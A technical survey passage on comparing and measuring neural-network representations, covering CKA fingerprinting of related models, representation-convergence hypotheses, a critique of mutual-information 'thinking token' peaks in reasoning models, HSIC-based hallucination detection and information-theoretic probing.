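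They also tried to evade detection by fine-tuning a model to make its representations differ from the original's. This ruined the model's abilities, and they concluded that developers could not evade detection this way. Davari and colleagues' results suggest that other methods might work. Multiplying each unit's activation by a different factor changes CKA, and in a simple network the next layer's weights can compensate exactly. Language models rescale their activations between layers, which makes this method harder but perhaps not impossible.

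CKA works well here because the comparison is narrow. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed set of inputs and had examples of both related and unrelated models for reference. The gap between the two groups' scores was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups. A threshold chosen on one set of inputs may therefore not work on another.

### The claim that models converge

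In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their architectures and training data differ. They reported that more capable vision models had more similar representations. They also found increasing similarity between vision models and language models that had been trained separately. If a vision model represents two pictures similarly, a language model tends to represent their captions similarly.

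The main evidence for convergence came from nearest-neighbour overlap. Larger models usually have wider layers and more of them, and both raise similarity scores by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for these effects with the shuffled baselines described earlier. After the correction, the increase in similarity with model size largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures but persisted for neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other.

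Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain the disagreement by arranging the criteria for similarity in a lattice, with the full convergence that Huh and colleagues claimed at the top. Neighbour overlap is near the bottom, so evidence for it only weakly supports full convergence. That seems right, but neighbour overlap is still a real finding, because two models trained on different kinds of data have no obvious reason to agree on neighbours unless both reflect something in what the data describe. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical of the hypothesis and argues that, without a better account of what a representation is about, researchers risk mistaking spurious correlation for shared content.

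### Near neighbours and broad layout

Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models and found what looks like the reverse of Gröger and colleagues' result. On ordinary web text, the correlation between two models' distances was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences. It fell to about 0.31 when they kept only pairs in which one sentence was among the nearest 20% of the set to the other, and to about 0.10 for the nearest 0.5%.

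Wu and Khosla point out that the two results are compatible. Gröger and colleagues asked whether similarity grows as models become more capable, while Wu and Khosla asked how similar models are at each scale, and global similarity can be high without growing.

The value of 0.10 probably understates local agreement. Wu and Khosla keep a pair of sentences if they are neighbours in *either* model. If the models were unrelated, most of the selected pairs would be close in one model and at an arbitrary distance in the other, which alone would produce a correlation of about −0.6 in the simplest case. Wu and Khosla also got the same pattern with a smooth weighting that avoids this problem, so the selection does not fully explain the gap. But nearby pairs also cover a narrow range of distances, which lowers the correlation even if the models disagree by the same amount at every distance.

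In other experiments, they tested what the agreement depends on by giving one model the original sentences and the other an altered version, then measuring how far the correlation fell.

| Change to one model's input | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Words in random order | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Content words only, shuffled | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.43 | 0.18 |

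Swapping the subject and object, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", hardly changed the correlation. This may partly be because Wu and Khosla averaged the activations over all tokens, and the two sentences contain the same words. Averaging doesn't remove all effects of word order, though, since random word order had a large effect. The result for negation is also hard to interpret because adding or removing a negation changes the words as well as the logic. Wu and Khosla note that the effect of negation grew through the middle layers, which suggests that the change in words doesn't fully explain it.

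The correlation was still 0.31 when both models received lists of meaningless, invented words. The similarity on ordinary text therefore cannot come entirely from both models representing what the text means.

### A theory of shared structure

Doshi and colleagues offer an explanation for why translations of the same sentence have similar representations. They assume that language is hierarchical, and that different languages share the abstract upper levels but differ in the lower ones, such as vocabulary. They built pairs of artificial languages with this property, in which rules expand a single abstract symbol step by step into a string of tokens. The two languages share the rules near the top but have different rules near the bottom, so one abstract structure can produce a sentence in each language.

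The best way to predict the next token in these languages is known, and it works up from the tokens to the abstract symbols, then back down to the next token. If a network follows these steps layer by layer, its early and late layers deal with symbols specific to one language and its middle layers with shared ones. Similarity between translations should therefore peak in the middle layers, as researchers had already observed in real language models. Small transformers trained on the artificial languages showed this pattern, including when separate models learned the two languages. Similarity was higher when the languages shared more rules and when the models had more training data.

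In the theory, two languages can have the same arrangement of sentences but encode it along different directions in a model's activation space. CKA and neighbour overlap would then be high, but a probe trained on one language would fail on the other. Doshi and colleagues found that probes transferred only when the model's training data included sentences that mixed the languages. Halving the share of mixed material roughly doubled the amount of data needed for probes to transfer. With no mixing, the arrangements still became similar, but probes did not transfer well however much data the model had.

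They also predicted that removing the part of each layer that is linearly predictable from the previous layer would make translations look more similar, because this removes language-specific detail carried forward from earlier layers. The prediction held in most layers of the language models Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, for English paired with Romanian and with Polish. This is the best evidence that the theory applies beyond its artificial languages. Because the theory assumes that the data share a hierarchy, it explains how such a hierarchy could make models similar, but it does not show that all capable models converge.

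### Similar representations and different reasoning

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether models with similar representations also reason similarly. They gave 14 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and compared the models' activations at the last token of each problem. CKA averaged 0.90 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.83 on problems that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models converge because they represent reality correctly.

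The result depends on the subject. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 in common sense, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics. The average of the four differences is only 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all the problems are pooled. Much of the pooled difference may therefore come from hard and easy problems having different mixes of subjects. Usama and Chang suggest that successful models have to use similar methods in mathematics because few methods are correct, but they acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

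They also split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.88 before that layer and 0.27 after it. They conclude that models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently. This is plausible, but another of their analyses gives a CKA of 0.92 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.27.

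Untrained models were more similar to each other than trained models were, with an average CKA of 0.86 compared with 0.61. Architecture alone can therefore produce high scores. The similarity between trained models is not necessarily left over from their untrained state, since training could remove one kind of similarity and create another.

A raw CKA score means little outside its own study. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 0.24 between unrelated language models, while Usama and Chang found 0.88 between the earlier layers of the unrelated models they compared. Both studies used linear CKA on models of roughly similar sizes, but they used different inputs and layers.

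The similarity of two models' representations seems to be related to how the models behave together. Potter and colleagues had 23 language models play games in all 276 pairs, including each model with itself. In one game, a model had to guess its partner's secret word from a one-word hint. The predicted number of correct guesses was 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. In creative tasks such as writing stories, more similar pairs produced less novel work. These associations held after controlling for model size and differences in performance, and they were strongest for similarity in the early layers.

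This does not show that similar representations cause better cooperation. Models from the same family tend to have higher CKA and are also likely to share training data and habits of wording, which could help them guess each other's words. The CKA scores may partly measure how closely two models are related, which CKA reliably detected in the fingerprinting experiments.

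## Measuring information about inputs and answers in language models

An image classifier computes one vector per image at each layer and assigns the image a label from a short list. A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer and predicts the next token at each position. To measure information in a language model, researchers therefore have to decide what counts as one sample, which token's vector represents it, and what counts as the answer.

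### Samples, vectors and answers

A sample can be a whole text or a single token. With tokens as samples, 1,000 texts of 500 tokens give half a million vectors per layer. But tokens from the same text share a topic and a style, so these vectors provide much less evidence than half a million independent samples would. Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole texts rather than individual tokens.

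The measurement also depends on which vector is used. At the last layer, the model uses the vector at each position to score every possible next token, so that vector may reflect the next token more than the one the model has just read.

The input to a language model is the whole preceding context, and almost any passage of a few dozen tokens occurs only once in a dataset. The exact mutual information between the context and the vector is therefore usually the uninformative constant described in earlier sections. Researchers avoid this problem by replacing the context with something coarser, such as the current token or the last two or three tokens.

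Two studies that both report "information about the answer" may be measuring very different things, because the answer can be the next token, the final answer to a question, a full worked solution, or whether the model's own answer is correct. A yes-or-no answer has at most 1 bit of entropy, while a worked solution may have hundreds of bits.

### Soft bins for directions

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measured an information plane for large language models. Ordinary bins need too much memory at this scale, so they used a softer version. They first rescale every vector to length 1, which leaves only its direction. They then draw n random reference points on the same sphere and compute the cosine cᵢ between the vector and each point. A softmax turns these cosines into shares that add up to one:

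share of point i = exp(cᵢ/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/ε)

The temperature ε controls how evenly a vector spreads over the points. Averaging the shares over all tokens gives a distribution over the n points, and its entropy is H(T). Averaging only over tokens with a given label x gives H(T|x). The information is the difference

I(X;T) = H(T) − Σ p(x) H(T|x)

Conklin and colleagues divide the entropies by log n and average the results over layers, so their scores are fractions of the maximum entropy, not bits.

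Suppose there are two reference points in opposite directions and two equally common tokens. One token's vectors always point at the first reference point, and the other's at the second. The vector identifies the token, so the true information is 1 bit. The soft estimate is 0.87 bits at temperature ε = 0.5, 0.47 at ε = 1 and 0.03 at ε = 5. The temperature thus has much the same effect as noise or a bandwidth. Conklin and colleagues calibrate it to compare models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

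If we treat the shares as the probabilities of randomly assigning the vector to each point, this estimator's score is the exact mutual information between the label and the assigned point. By the data processing inequality, the score cannot exceed the information the vector carries about the label. With a finite sample, though, rare labels bias the score upward, because a context that occurs once has only one vector, and the sample therefore understates how much its vectors would vary across occurrences.

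That bias limits how much context they can include. They label each position's input by the preceding tokens and its output by the following tokens, using one to four tokens. They find that the estimates are reliable up to three tokens, but that the data become increasingly sparse at four. Most of their results use a single token on each side.

### Compression during pre-training

Conklin and colleagues tracked OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through pre-training, using 10,000 samples from a large web crawl. The model's representations first gained information about the output, then slowly lost information about the input as the model's loss levelled off. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters showed little of this compression late in training.

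They summarise each model by its "optimality", the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which is 1 when all the measured information that the representation T contains about the input X is also information about the output Y. The ratio ended up close to 1 for models from five families. Across six families, it correlated with performance on six benchmarks. They also used human preference labels as X, and the resulting score predicted performance across 47 models with a correlation of 0.76, which corresponds to 58% of the variance. However, models from the same family are not independent data points, and larger models may have both higher scores and better performance.

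The two phases resemble those that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017, but the explanation based on saturating tanh units does not directly apply. Rescaling every vector to length 1 also removes any effect of growing activations. The main difficulty is how to define X. Suppose X is the current token, and a model learns to give "bank" different vectors in sentences about rivers and sentences about money. The vectors for "bank" spread out, H(T|x) rises, and the measured information about the current token may fall. The plot can therefore show compression even though the model has added detail about the context. Comparing the scores for one, two and three tokens of context helps to distinguish this from a real loss of information.

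The limit of 1 on the ratio has a similar problem. If X is the whole context, the data processing inequality guarantees that I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;T). This guarantee fails if X is only the current token, because the vector also depends on earlier tokens. A late layer could even lose information about the current token and still predict the next one well. Conklin and colleagues also note that their bound is looser than the true information bottleneck curve. The correlation with benchmarks may still be useful, but a ratio near 1 for single tokens does not show that a model compresses its training data optimally.

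### Expert selections

In a mixture-of-experts language model, each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. These choices are discrete, so their mutual information is finite without bins, noise or a kernel. Mutual information also does not change when the experts are renumbered, which is an advantage because their numbering is arbitrary.

If two layers each choose one of 64 experts per token, the mutual information between their choices is at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. We can estimate it by counting how often each of the 4,096 pairs occurs. If the choices were independent, this estimate would be too high by about 63²/(2N ln 2) bits for N tokens, which is 0.29 bits for 10,000 tokens and 0.003 bits for a million. But many models choose several experts per token. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 experts out of 64, so most combinations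 occur at most once in a sample, and the estimate again approaches the logarithm of the sample size. We can instead measure the information for each expert separately, but this misses information carried by combinations of experts.

Even a precise estimate of the mutual information between expert choices in two layers doesn't establish that one choice influences the other. If the router sends "the" to expert 3 in one layer and expert 7 in the next, the two choices will be dependent across tokens because both depend on the token type. Measuring the information separately for each token type and then averaging removes this source of dependence.

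### Entropy from layer to layer

Oscar Skean and colleagues applied matrix-based entropy to language models in *Layer by Layer* (2025). In one version of the measure, they take all the token vectors of a single prompt at a given layer, build their Gram matrix and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues. A low value means the vectors lie mostly along a few directions. This version measures spread within a prompt without using labels or answers.

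In models trained to predict the next token, they found that this entropy often falls in the middle layers and rises again later. They also tested each layer's vectors on 32 text-embedding tasks, such as classification and clustering, and middle layers often did better than the last one. One possible reason is that predicting the next token leaves the last layer less room to represent other properties of the text.

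The entropy could fall simply because some token vectors become much longer than others, even if the model isn't summarizing the prompt's meaning. Skean and colleagues use a linear kernel and divide the Gram matrix by its trace, so longer vectors count for more. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens with perpendicular vectors of equal length. The entropy is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. If one vector becomes 100 times longer and the other 99 stay the same, the entropy drops to 0.14 bits. Rescaling each vector to length 1 first would keep the entropy at 6.64 bits.

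Enrique Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed later in 2025 that the first token often has such a vector, with extremely large activations in the middle layers, and that these activations produce the dip in entropy. Certain images similarly dominated CKA in wide and deep networks. Skean and colleagues' result on embedding tasks does not depend on the entropy, so it still stands.

### Peaks during reasoning

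The best-known study of information about answers in language models is about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether some steps carry much more information about the correct answer than others.

The researchers sampled 100 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions, and had six reasoning models solve them. Five were DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are Qwen or Llama models trained further on reasoning, and the sixth was QwQ-32B. For each generated token, they recorded the last-layer vector from which the model predicted it. They also fed the reference answer into the model by itself and recorded a vector for it. They computed HSIC between the two vectors with a Gaussian kernel, choosing its width σ by a grid search between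 50 and 400, and called the result mutual information.

Most tokens had fairly steady scores, with occasional spikes. A score counts as a peak if it is above Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁), a standard rule for outliers. Q₁ and Q₃ are the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the scores in a response.

| Reasoning model | Peaks per response | Share of tokens | Mean score, original model | Mean score, reasoning model |
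|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.6 | 0.5% | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.5 | 4.8% | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.3 | 3.6% | 1.31 | 3.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10.8 | 2.1% | 1.77 | 4.04 |
| QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 1.1% | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 16.6 | 3.2% | 0.04 | 0.06 |

To see which words the peaks correspond to, they converted the peak vectors into the tokens the model would predict from them. Common ones were "So", "Let", "Hmm", "Okay" and "Wait", which they called thinking tokens. For QwQ-32B, the list also included "the" and "we". They concluded that thinking tokens are information peaks and that models need them to reason well.

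The outlier rule flags some values in almost any long list, so the shares in the table are not by themselves evidence of special events. The rule would flag 0.35% of values from a normal distribution and 4.8% from an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail. The observed shares span almost the same range, from 0.5% to 4.8%. The heights of the peaks are a little more informative. Measured from the median in units of Q₃ − Q₁, the average peak would be 2.2 for normal values and 3.0 for exponential ones. It was 2.6 to 3.3 in four of the reasoning models and 4.5 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so only that model's peaks are clearly higher than an ordinary long tail would produce.

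The measurements also seem to cover only the beginning of each response. The average length was between 490 and 512 tokens for every model, and exactly 512 for the 70-billion-parameter model, which suggests that responses were cut off at 512 tokens. Reasoning models often need far more than that for a competition problem, so many of these responses probably stopped before reaching an answer.

### Coordinates as samples

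HSIC compares n paired samples, so the meaning of the score depends on what those samples are. For each problem and token, Qian and colleagues compare one token vector with one answer vector. The samples are probably the coordinates of these vectors, with the first coordinate of one paired with the first coordinate of the other, and so on. If each whole vector were a sample, n would be 1 and the formula would divide zero by zero. The samples can't be the 100 problems either, because the paper plots a separate curve for each problem.

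A follow-up study, *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026), supports this reading. Yauw, Kou and Yang computed the same score from the first 512 coordinates of each vector and say that this follows Qian and colleagues' implementation.

In the earlier four-input example, B held a unit's activations for four inputs (3, 1, −1 and −3), and y held their labels (1, 1, −1 and −1). The linear CKA of 0.8 meant that the unit's activation varied with the label from input to input. Now suppose that B and y are instead a token's vector and an answer's vector from one problem, with four coordinates each. The arithmetic is the same, but 0.8 now means only that the two vectors tend to be large and small in the same coordinates. It measures how similar the two vectors are, much as a cosine does, and the calculation uses no other problems or possible answers.

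Mutual information with the answer depends on how a representation changes when the answer changes. A vector that is the same for every problem carries no information about the answer, yet it could resemble every answer vector and so get a high similarity score on each problem. A vector could also identify the answer perfectly but score low because it encodes the answer in a direction unlike the answer's own vector. Rotating the axes of the activations can also change the similarity score, but it would not change HSIC computed across problems.

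This gives a fairly ordinary explanation for the peaks. In the final version of the paper, the reference answer includes both the worked solution and the result, and solutions in MATH are full of words such as "so" and "therefore". The last-layer vectors that lead to "So" or "Let" may resemble the reference answer's vector only because that answer is mathematical prose. A direct check would pair each token's vector with the answer to a different problem. If the same peaks appeared, they would not depend on the answer to the problem being solved.

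### Scores above 1

Some of the scores are also too large for the paper's formula. All entries of a Gaussian Gram matrix lie between 0 and 1. If their mean is m, the matrix's HSIC with itself is at most (m − m²) · n²/(n−1)², which is largest at m = ½. HSIC between two such matrices cannot exceed the larger of their HSICs with themselves, so with 512 samples it is at most 0.251. The Llama scores are within this limit, but the Qwen scores of 1.3 to 4.0 exceed it, so the code must calculate something other than the formula in the paper.

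The most likely candidate is normalised HSIC, tr(R_K R_L), which can be as large as n − 1. Qian and colleagues cite Wan-Duo Kurt Ma and colleagues' *The HSIC Bottleneck* (2020) for their estimator, and *The HSIC Bottleneck* trains networks with the normalised version. The normalised score sums squared correlations over several patterns in the coordinates. Each pattern contributes at most 1, so a mean of 4.04 would require at least five patterns.

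The follow-up study's results also suggest that the code does more than multiply ordinary HSIC by a constant. When σ is large compared with the activations, ordinary HSIC is proportional to 1/σ⁴, so doubling σ should divide the score by 16. Yauw and colleagues found that doubling σ from 100 to 200 lowered the average peak only from 0.45 to 0.27 in mathematics and from 0.19 to 0.10 in code. Normalisation would explain this slower decline, because it gives weak patterns nearly the same weight as strong ones until the small constant ε dominates. This is an inference from the published numbers, and confirming it would require checking the code.

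Scores cannot be compared across model families, whichever formula the code uses. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scores about 67 times as high as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and differences in the size of the activations and in σ are a more plausible explanation than a 67-fold difference in information about the answers. The same caution applies to the finding that reasoning models score higher than the models they came from, since further training can change the scale of the activations.

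### Bounds on errors

Qian and colleagues connect the peaks to correct answers with two bounds on the error probability p_e:

p_e ≥ [ H(y) − S − H_b(p_e) ] / log(|𝒴| − 1)

p_e ≤ ½ [ H(y) − S ]

Here |𝒴| is the number of possible answers, H_b(p_e) is the entropy of whether the model makes an error, and S is the total information about the answer in all the token vectors:

S = Σⱼ I(y; hⱼ | h₁, …, hⱼ₋₁)

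Each term counts only what vector hⱼ adds to the vectors before it. The scores in the experiments compare each vector with the answer separately, so they count repeated information more than once. Suppose 500 token vectors all carry the same one bit about the answer. Their separate values add up to 500 bits, but S is 1 bit. A peak may therefore add nothing to S, even if its score measures mutual information exactly.

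Reasoning cannot add any information about the answer in these experiments. The models generate text at temperature 0, so the question determines every later token and every vector. By the data processing inequality, S cannot exceed the information in the question, and a well-posed mathematics problem already determines its answer. If the first vector distinguishes all the questions, it contains all this information and every later term in S is zero. The written steps instead provide computation, which Shannon's mutual information does not measure. This computation turns information that is hard to use into an answer that the model can write down.

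The first bound is a version of Fano's inequality and holds for the model's own errors. The second holds only for an ideal decoder, because its proof assumes that the prediction is always the most probable answer given the vectors. For example, if the vectors completely determine the answer to a yes-or-no question but the model always writes the opposite, S equals H(y) and the second bound gives an error of zero, while the model's actual error is 100%.

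Qian and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. The conference version of their paper adds that S has a fixed maximum and that longer reasoning can accumulate noise. They present the bounds as a theoretical connection between peaks and performance, but the bounds do not establish that connection for the quantities they measured.

### Suppressing thinking tokens

The suppression experiment is stronger evidence because it does not depend on what the score means. Qian and colleagues set the probability of chosen thinking tokens to zero during generation and tested the models on mathematics benchmarks. Performance fell substantially, while suppressing the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little or no effect. Performance sometimes improved as they suppressed more thinking tokens, which they attribute to the models substituting phrases such as "But wait" for "Wait".

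Qian and colleagues' comparison between banning thinking tokens and banning random tokens may mostly reflect how common the tokens are. Their cleaned list of thinking tokens contains "So", "Let", "I", "But", "Then", "If" and "To". A model that cannot write these words has to rephrase most of its sentences. A random token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000 is unlikely to come up, so banning it usually changes nothing. Qian and colleagues do not describe matching the two groups by frequency. Before cleaning, the list also contained punctuation and single characters, and they mention removing those only for a later experiment.

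The experiment also tests the effect of particular words rather than of peaks, because it bans every "So", whether or not the vector behind it had a high score. A closer test would intervene at the peaks and, for comparison, at equally common words elsewhere in the response.

Other researchers have found that models can often do without the most typical thinking tokens. In 2025, Chenlong Wang and colleagues suppressed words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" in five series of reasoning models and tested them on ten benchmarks covering text, images and video. The maximum reduction in reasoning length ranged from 27% to 51% across the series, with no loss of overall performance. The two results are compatible if most of the damage in the earlier experiment came from removing ordinary connecting words. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that reflective words themselves are crucial.

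Qian and colleagues also used thinking tokens to improve performance. In one method, a vector passes through the same layer twice whenever the model generates a thinking token. This raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B on AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, by 20% relative to its original accuracy, which is at most five more correct answers. The other method appends a thinking token when the model stops early, to make it continue reasoning. On the easier GSM8K problems, the original model stopped improving at about 1,024 tokens, while the modified one continued to improve. On AIME24, the modified model was sometimes worse at intermediate lengths and overtook the original only beyond 6,144 tokens. Both methods rely on particular words and do not use the information score during generation. The gains may come from extra computation, and a comparison with other trigger words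 could test this.

### Peaks in other subjects

Yauw and colleagues looked for peaks in three of the R1-Distill models on 200 problems in each of four subjects. They used σ = 50 for the two Qwen models and the median distance between token vectors for Llama. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one peak.

| Reasoning model | Mathematics | Code | Logic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
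| Qwen-7B | 63.0 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-14B | 35.0 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Llama-8B | 96.5 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 89.5 |

The answer variable differs from column to column. For mathematics it is a number of one or two tokens, and for code it is a reference program. For logic it is a sentence stating whether an expression is true, because using only the word "True" or "False" made the scores degenerate. For common sense it is an explanation of 52 to 74 tokens. The need for a longer answer in logic suggests that the score depends on the form of the answer text as well as its content.

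The bandwidth matters just as much. Yauw and colleagues repeated the analysis of Qwen-7B with other values of σ.

| σ | Mathematics | Code | Logic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.0 | 89.5 | 41.5 | 46.5 |
| 25 | 52.0 | 91.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 62.5 | 94.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 200 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 60.5 | 88.0 |

Peaks are therefore absent in logic only at a few bandwidths. The value for code at σ = 50 is 94.0% here and 79.5% in the first table, although the paper says the two analyses agree exactly. Yauw and colleagues attribute the missing peaks partly to Qwen-7B's smaller vectors, but they used the first 512 coordinates for every model.

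The tokens at the peaks also change with the bandwidth σ. When σ is small, most peaks fall on punctuation and spaces. At σ = 100 and above, words such as "So" and "The" become common in logic and common sense problems. In mathematics, the subject of the original study, the three most frequent peak tokens of Qwen-7B were punctuation, spaces or digits at every bandwidth. This is a serious problem for the claim that peaks mark moments of reflection. However, the mathematics problems were easier than those in MATH, and Yauw and colleagues found reasoning words at the peaks of Qwen-14B.

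The median rule may not suit the kernel used for Llama. If that kernel compares single coordinates, σ should be close to a typical difference between coordinates. The median rule uses the distance between whole vectors, which is about √512 ≈ 23 times larger for vectors with 512 similar coordinates. This is sensible when the samples are vectors, as in ordinary HSIC, but here it probably sets σ far too high.

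Yauw and colleagues then generated three responses to each mathematics problem with different random seeds and compared the sets of peak tokens. The number of tokens found in all three sets, divided by the number found in at least one, averaged 0.23 for Qwen-7B, 0.28 for Qwen-14B and 0.09 for Llama-8B. The most stable peak in each model was on the token that usually opens its responses, which was "First" for Qwen-7B, "Okay" for Qwen-14B and a line break for Llama-8B. Qwen-14B began all 200 mathematics responses with "Okay", so that word cannot distinguish one answer from another.

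### Peaks and correct answers

Yauw and colleagues also asked whether peaks indicate good reasoning. They called a problem "Genuine" if all three responses were correct and shared at least one peak token. They called it "Lucky" if at least one response was correct but the three shared no peak. In the main text, they report that Genuine problems had fewer and weaker peaks, based on effect sizes between −0.66 and −0.93 for the number of peaks.

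The appendix suggests the opposite. It gives an effect size of −1 when comparing Genuine problems with Lucky problems that had no peaks, so a negative sign must mean that Genuine problems had more peaks. The average peak in Llama-8B was also higher for Genuine problems (3.14) than for Lucky ones (2.85), again with a negative effect size. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, since only Genuine problems are required to have peaks. In Qwen-14B, 99 of the 120 Lucky problems had no peaks.

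It is less circular to compare problems that a model always solved with those it solved only sometimes or never. Among problems with peaks, the stability of the peaks did not differ significantly between these two groups in any of the three models.

The study's other main finding is that peaks usually fall on tokens for which the model's prediction settles only in the last layers. This was true of 63% to 94% of peaks, depending on the model and subject. But it was also true of 46% to 76% of all tokens, so a large overlap would occur by chance. The overlap probably exceeds chance in most cases, but the association is much weaker than it looks from the percentages for peaks alone.

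### Detecting hallucinations with HSIC

A dependence score can be useful without being an estimate of mutual information if researchers test it against known outcomes. Anwoy Chatterjee and colleagues did this in 2025 with HIDE, a method for detecting hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the given text does not support. They reasoned that a model's internal representations of its input and output should depend less on each other when it hallucinates. HIDE requires no training. It computes HSIC between these representations during a single generation and flags answers with low scores.

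Researchers tested HIDE, a method for detecting hallucinations, on four question-answering datasets with six open models. They measured its AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. HIDE's AUC was on average about 29% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best other single-generation method. Compared with the best methods that generate several answers and check whether they agree, HIDE had an AUC about 3% higher and took about 51% less computing time.

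Here too, the samples come from within one text. HSIC needs paired samples, but the tokens of a question have no natural partners among the tokens of an answer, so the score depends on how the method selects and matches them. The score also cannot directly distinguish truth from falsehood. A model may repeat a false claim from its prompt, which gives a strong dependence, or correctly recall a fact that the prompt does not mention, even if the dependence is weak. The AUC comparisons show that the score is still a useful signal on these datasets, and anyone can test it on other data in the same way, using labelled answers.

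## Testing whether a measured dependence reflects a feature the model uses

Labelled answers are enough to test a hallucination detector such as HIDE, but explaining how a network works takes more evidence. People often draw four separate conclusions from a high dependence score between a layer and a property: the layer contains information about the property, a simple decoder can read that information, the information sits in particular units or directions, and the model uses it. The first can be true even if the other three are false.

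Four equally likely inputs, each made of two bits a and b, are enough to show this. The property of interest is a. One layer copies both bits. Another layer scrambles them. Its unit v copies b, and its unit u computes the exclusive or (XOR) of a and b, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are equal. The units p and q belong to a later layer, described below.

| Input | a | b | u | v | p | q |
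|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₄ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The scrambling is invertible, since a is 1 exactly when u and v differ. So the scrambled layer contains the full bit about a. But a linear classifier gets at most three of the four inputs right, and the best logistic probe gives each value of a probability one half. Neither u nor v alone is related to a, and the average activation in every direction is the same for a = 0 and a = 1. If the next layer also gives u a weight of zero, the network's output cannot depend on a.

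### What a perfect probe finds

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, defined probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation and a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech. Because a probe's loss gives only a lower bound on this mutual information, they concluded that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex, and that the usual preference for simple probes is a mistake.

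Their definition has an awkward consequence. Suppose that BERT gives every word in every sentence a different vector, which is almost certain if the vectors are lists of real numbers. Anyone with unlimited computation could then recover the sentence S from its vectors. The vectors cannot contain more information than the sentence, because BERT computes them from it, and they cannot contain less, because they determine it. For any property Y,

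I(Y; BERT(S)) = I(Y; S)

A perfect probe would therefore measure how well sentences determine parts of speech, which is a property of language, not of BERT. An untrained network would give the same result if it mapped different sentences to different representations.

Pimentel and colleagues' measurements illustrate how real probes differ from perfect ones. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without either vector, 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 bits given the BERT vector, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits. The gain was positive in five of the eleven languages tested and zero or negative in the other six, with a low of −0.13 bits in Turkish.

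The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vector identifies the word and therefore its fastText vector. The probes were worse at extracting the information from BERT's vectors with the available training data. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, the gain was positive in all eleven languages and reached 0.55 bits in English.

Pimentel and colleagues suggested that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, although they did not define ease of extraction. Their suggestion seems the right reply to their own argument, because the later layers of a network are also limited decoders and may be unable to use information that only an ideal decoder could extract.

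### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give one definition of ease. They first choose a family V of permitted decoders, such as all logistic probes. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest average loss that any of its members can achieve:

H_V(Y|T) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(y|t) ]

(Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, since the family may only approach the minimum.) H_V(Y) is the same quantity for decoders that do not see T. The usable information is the difference:

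**I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)**

Every decoder family V must include decoders that ignore T, for instance by setting their weights to zero, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it is proportional to the variance that a linear regression explains. For a class label and logistic probes, usable information is the highest value that the probe lower bound could reach with unlimited data.

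The arrow in the formula matters because usable information can differ between the two directions. For example, cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to invert.

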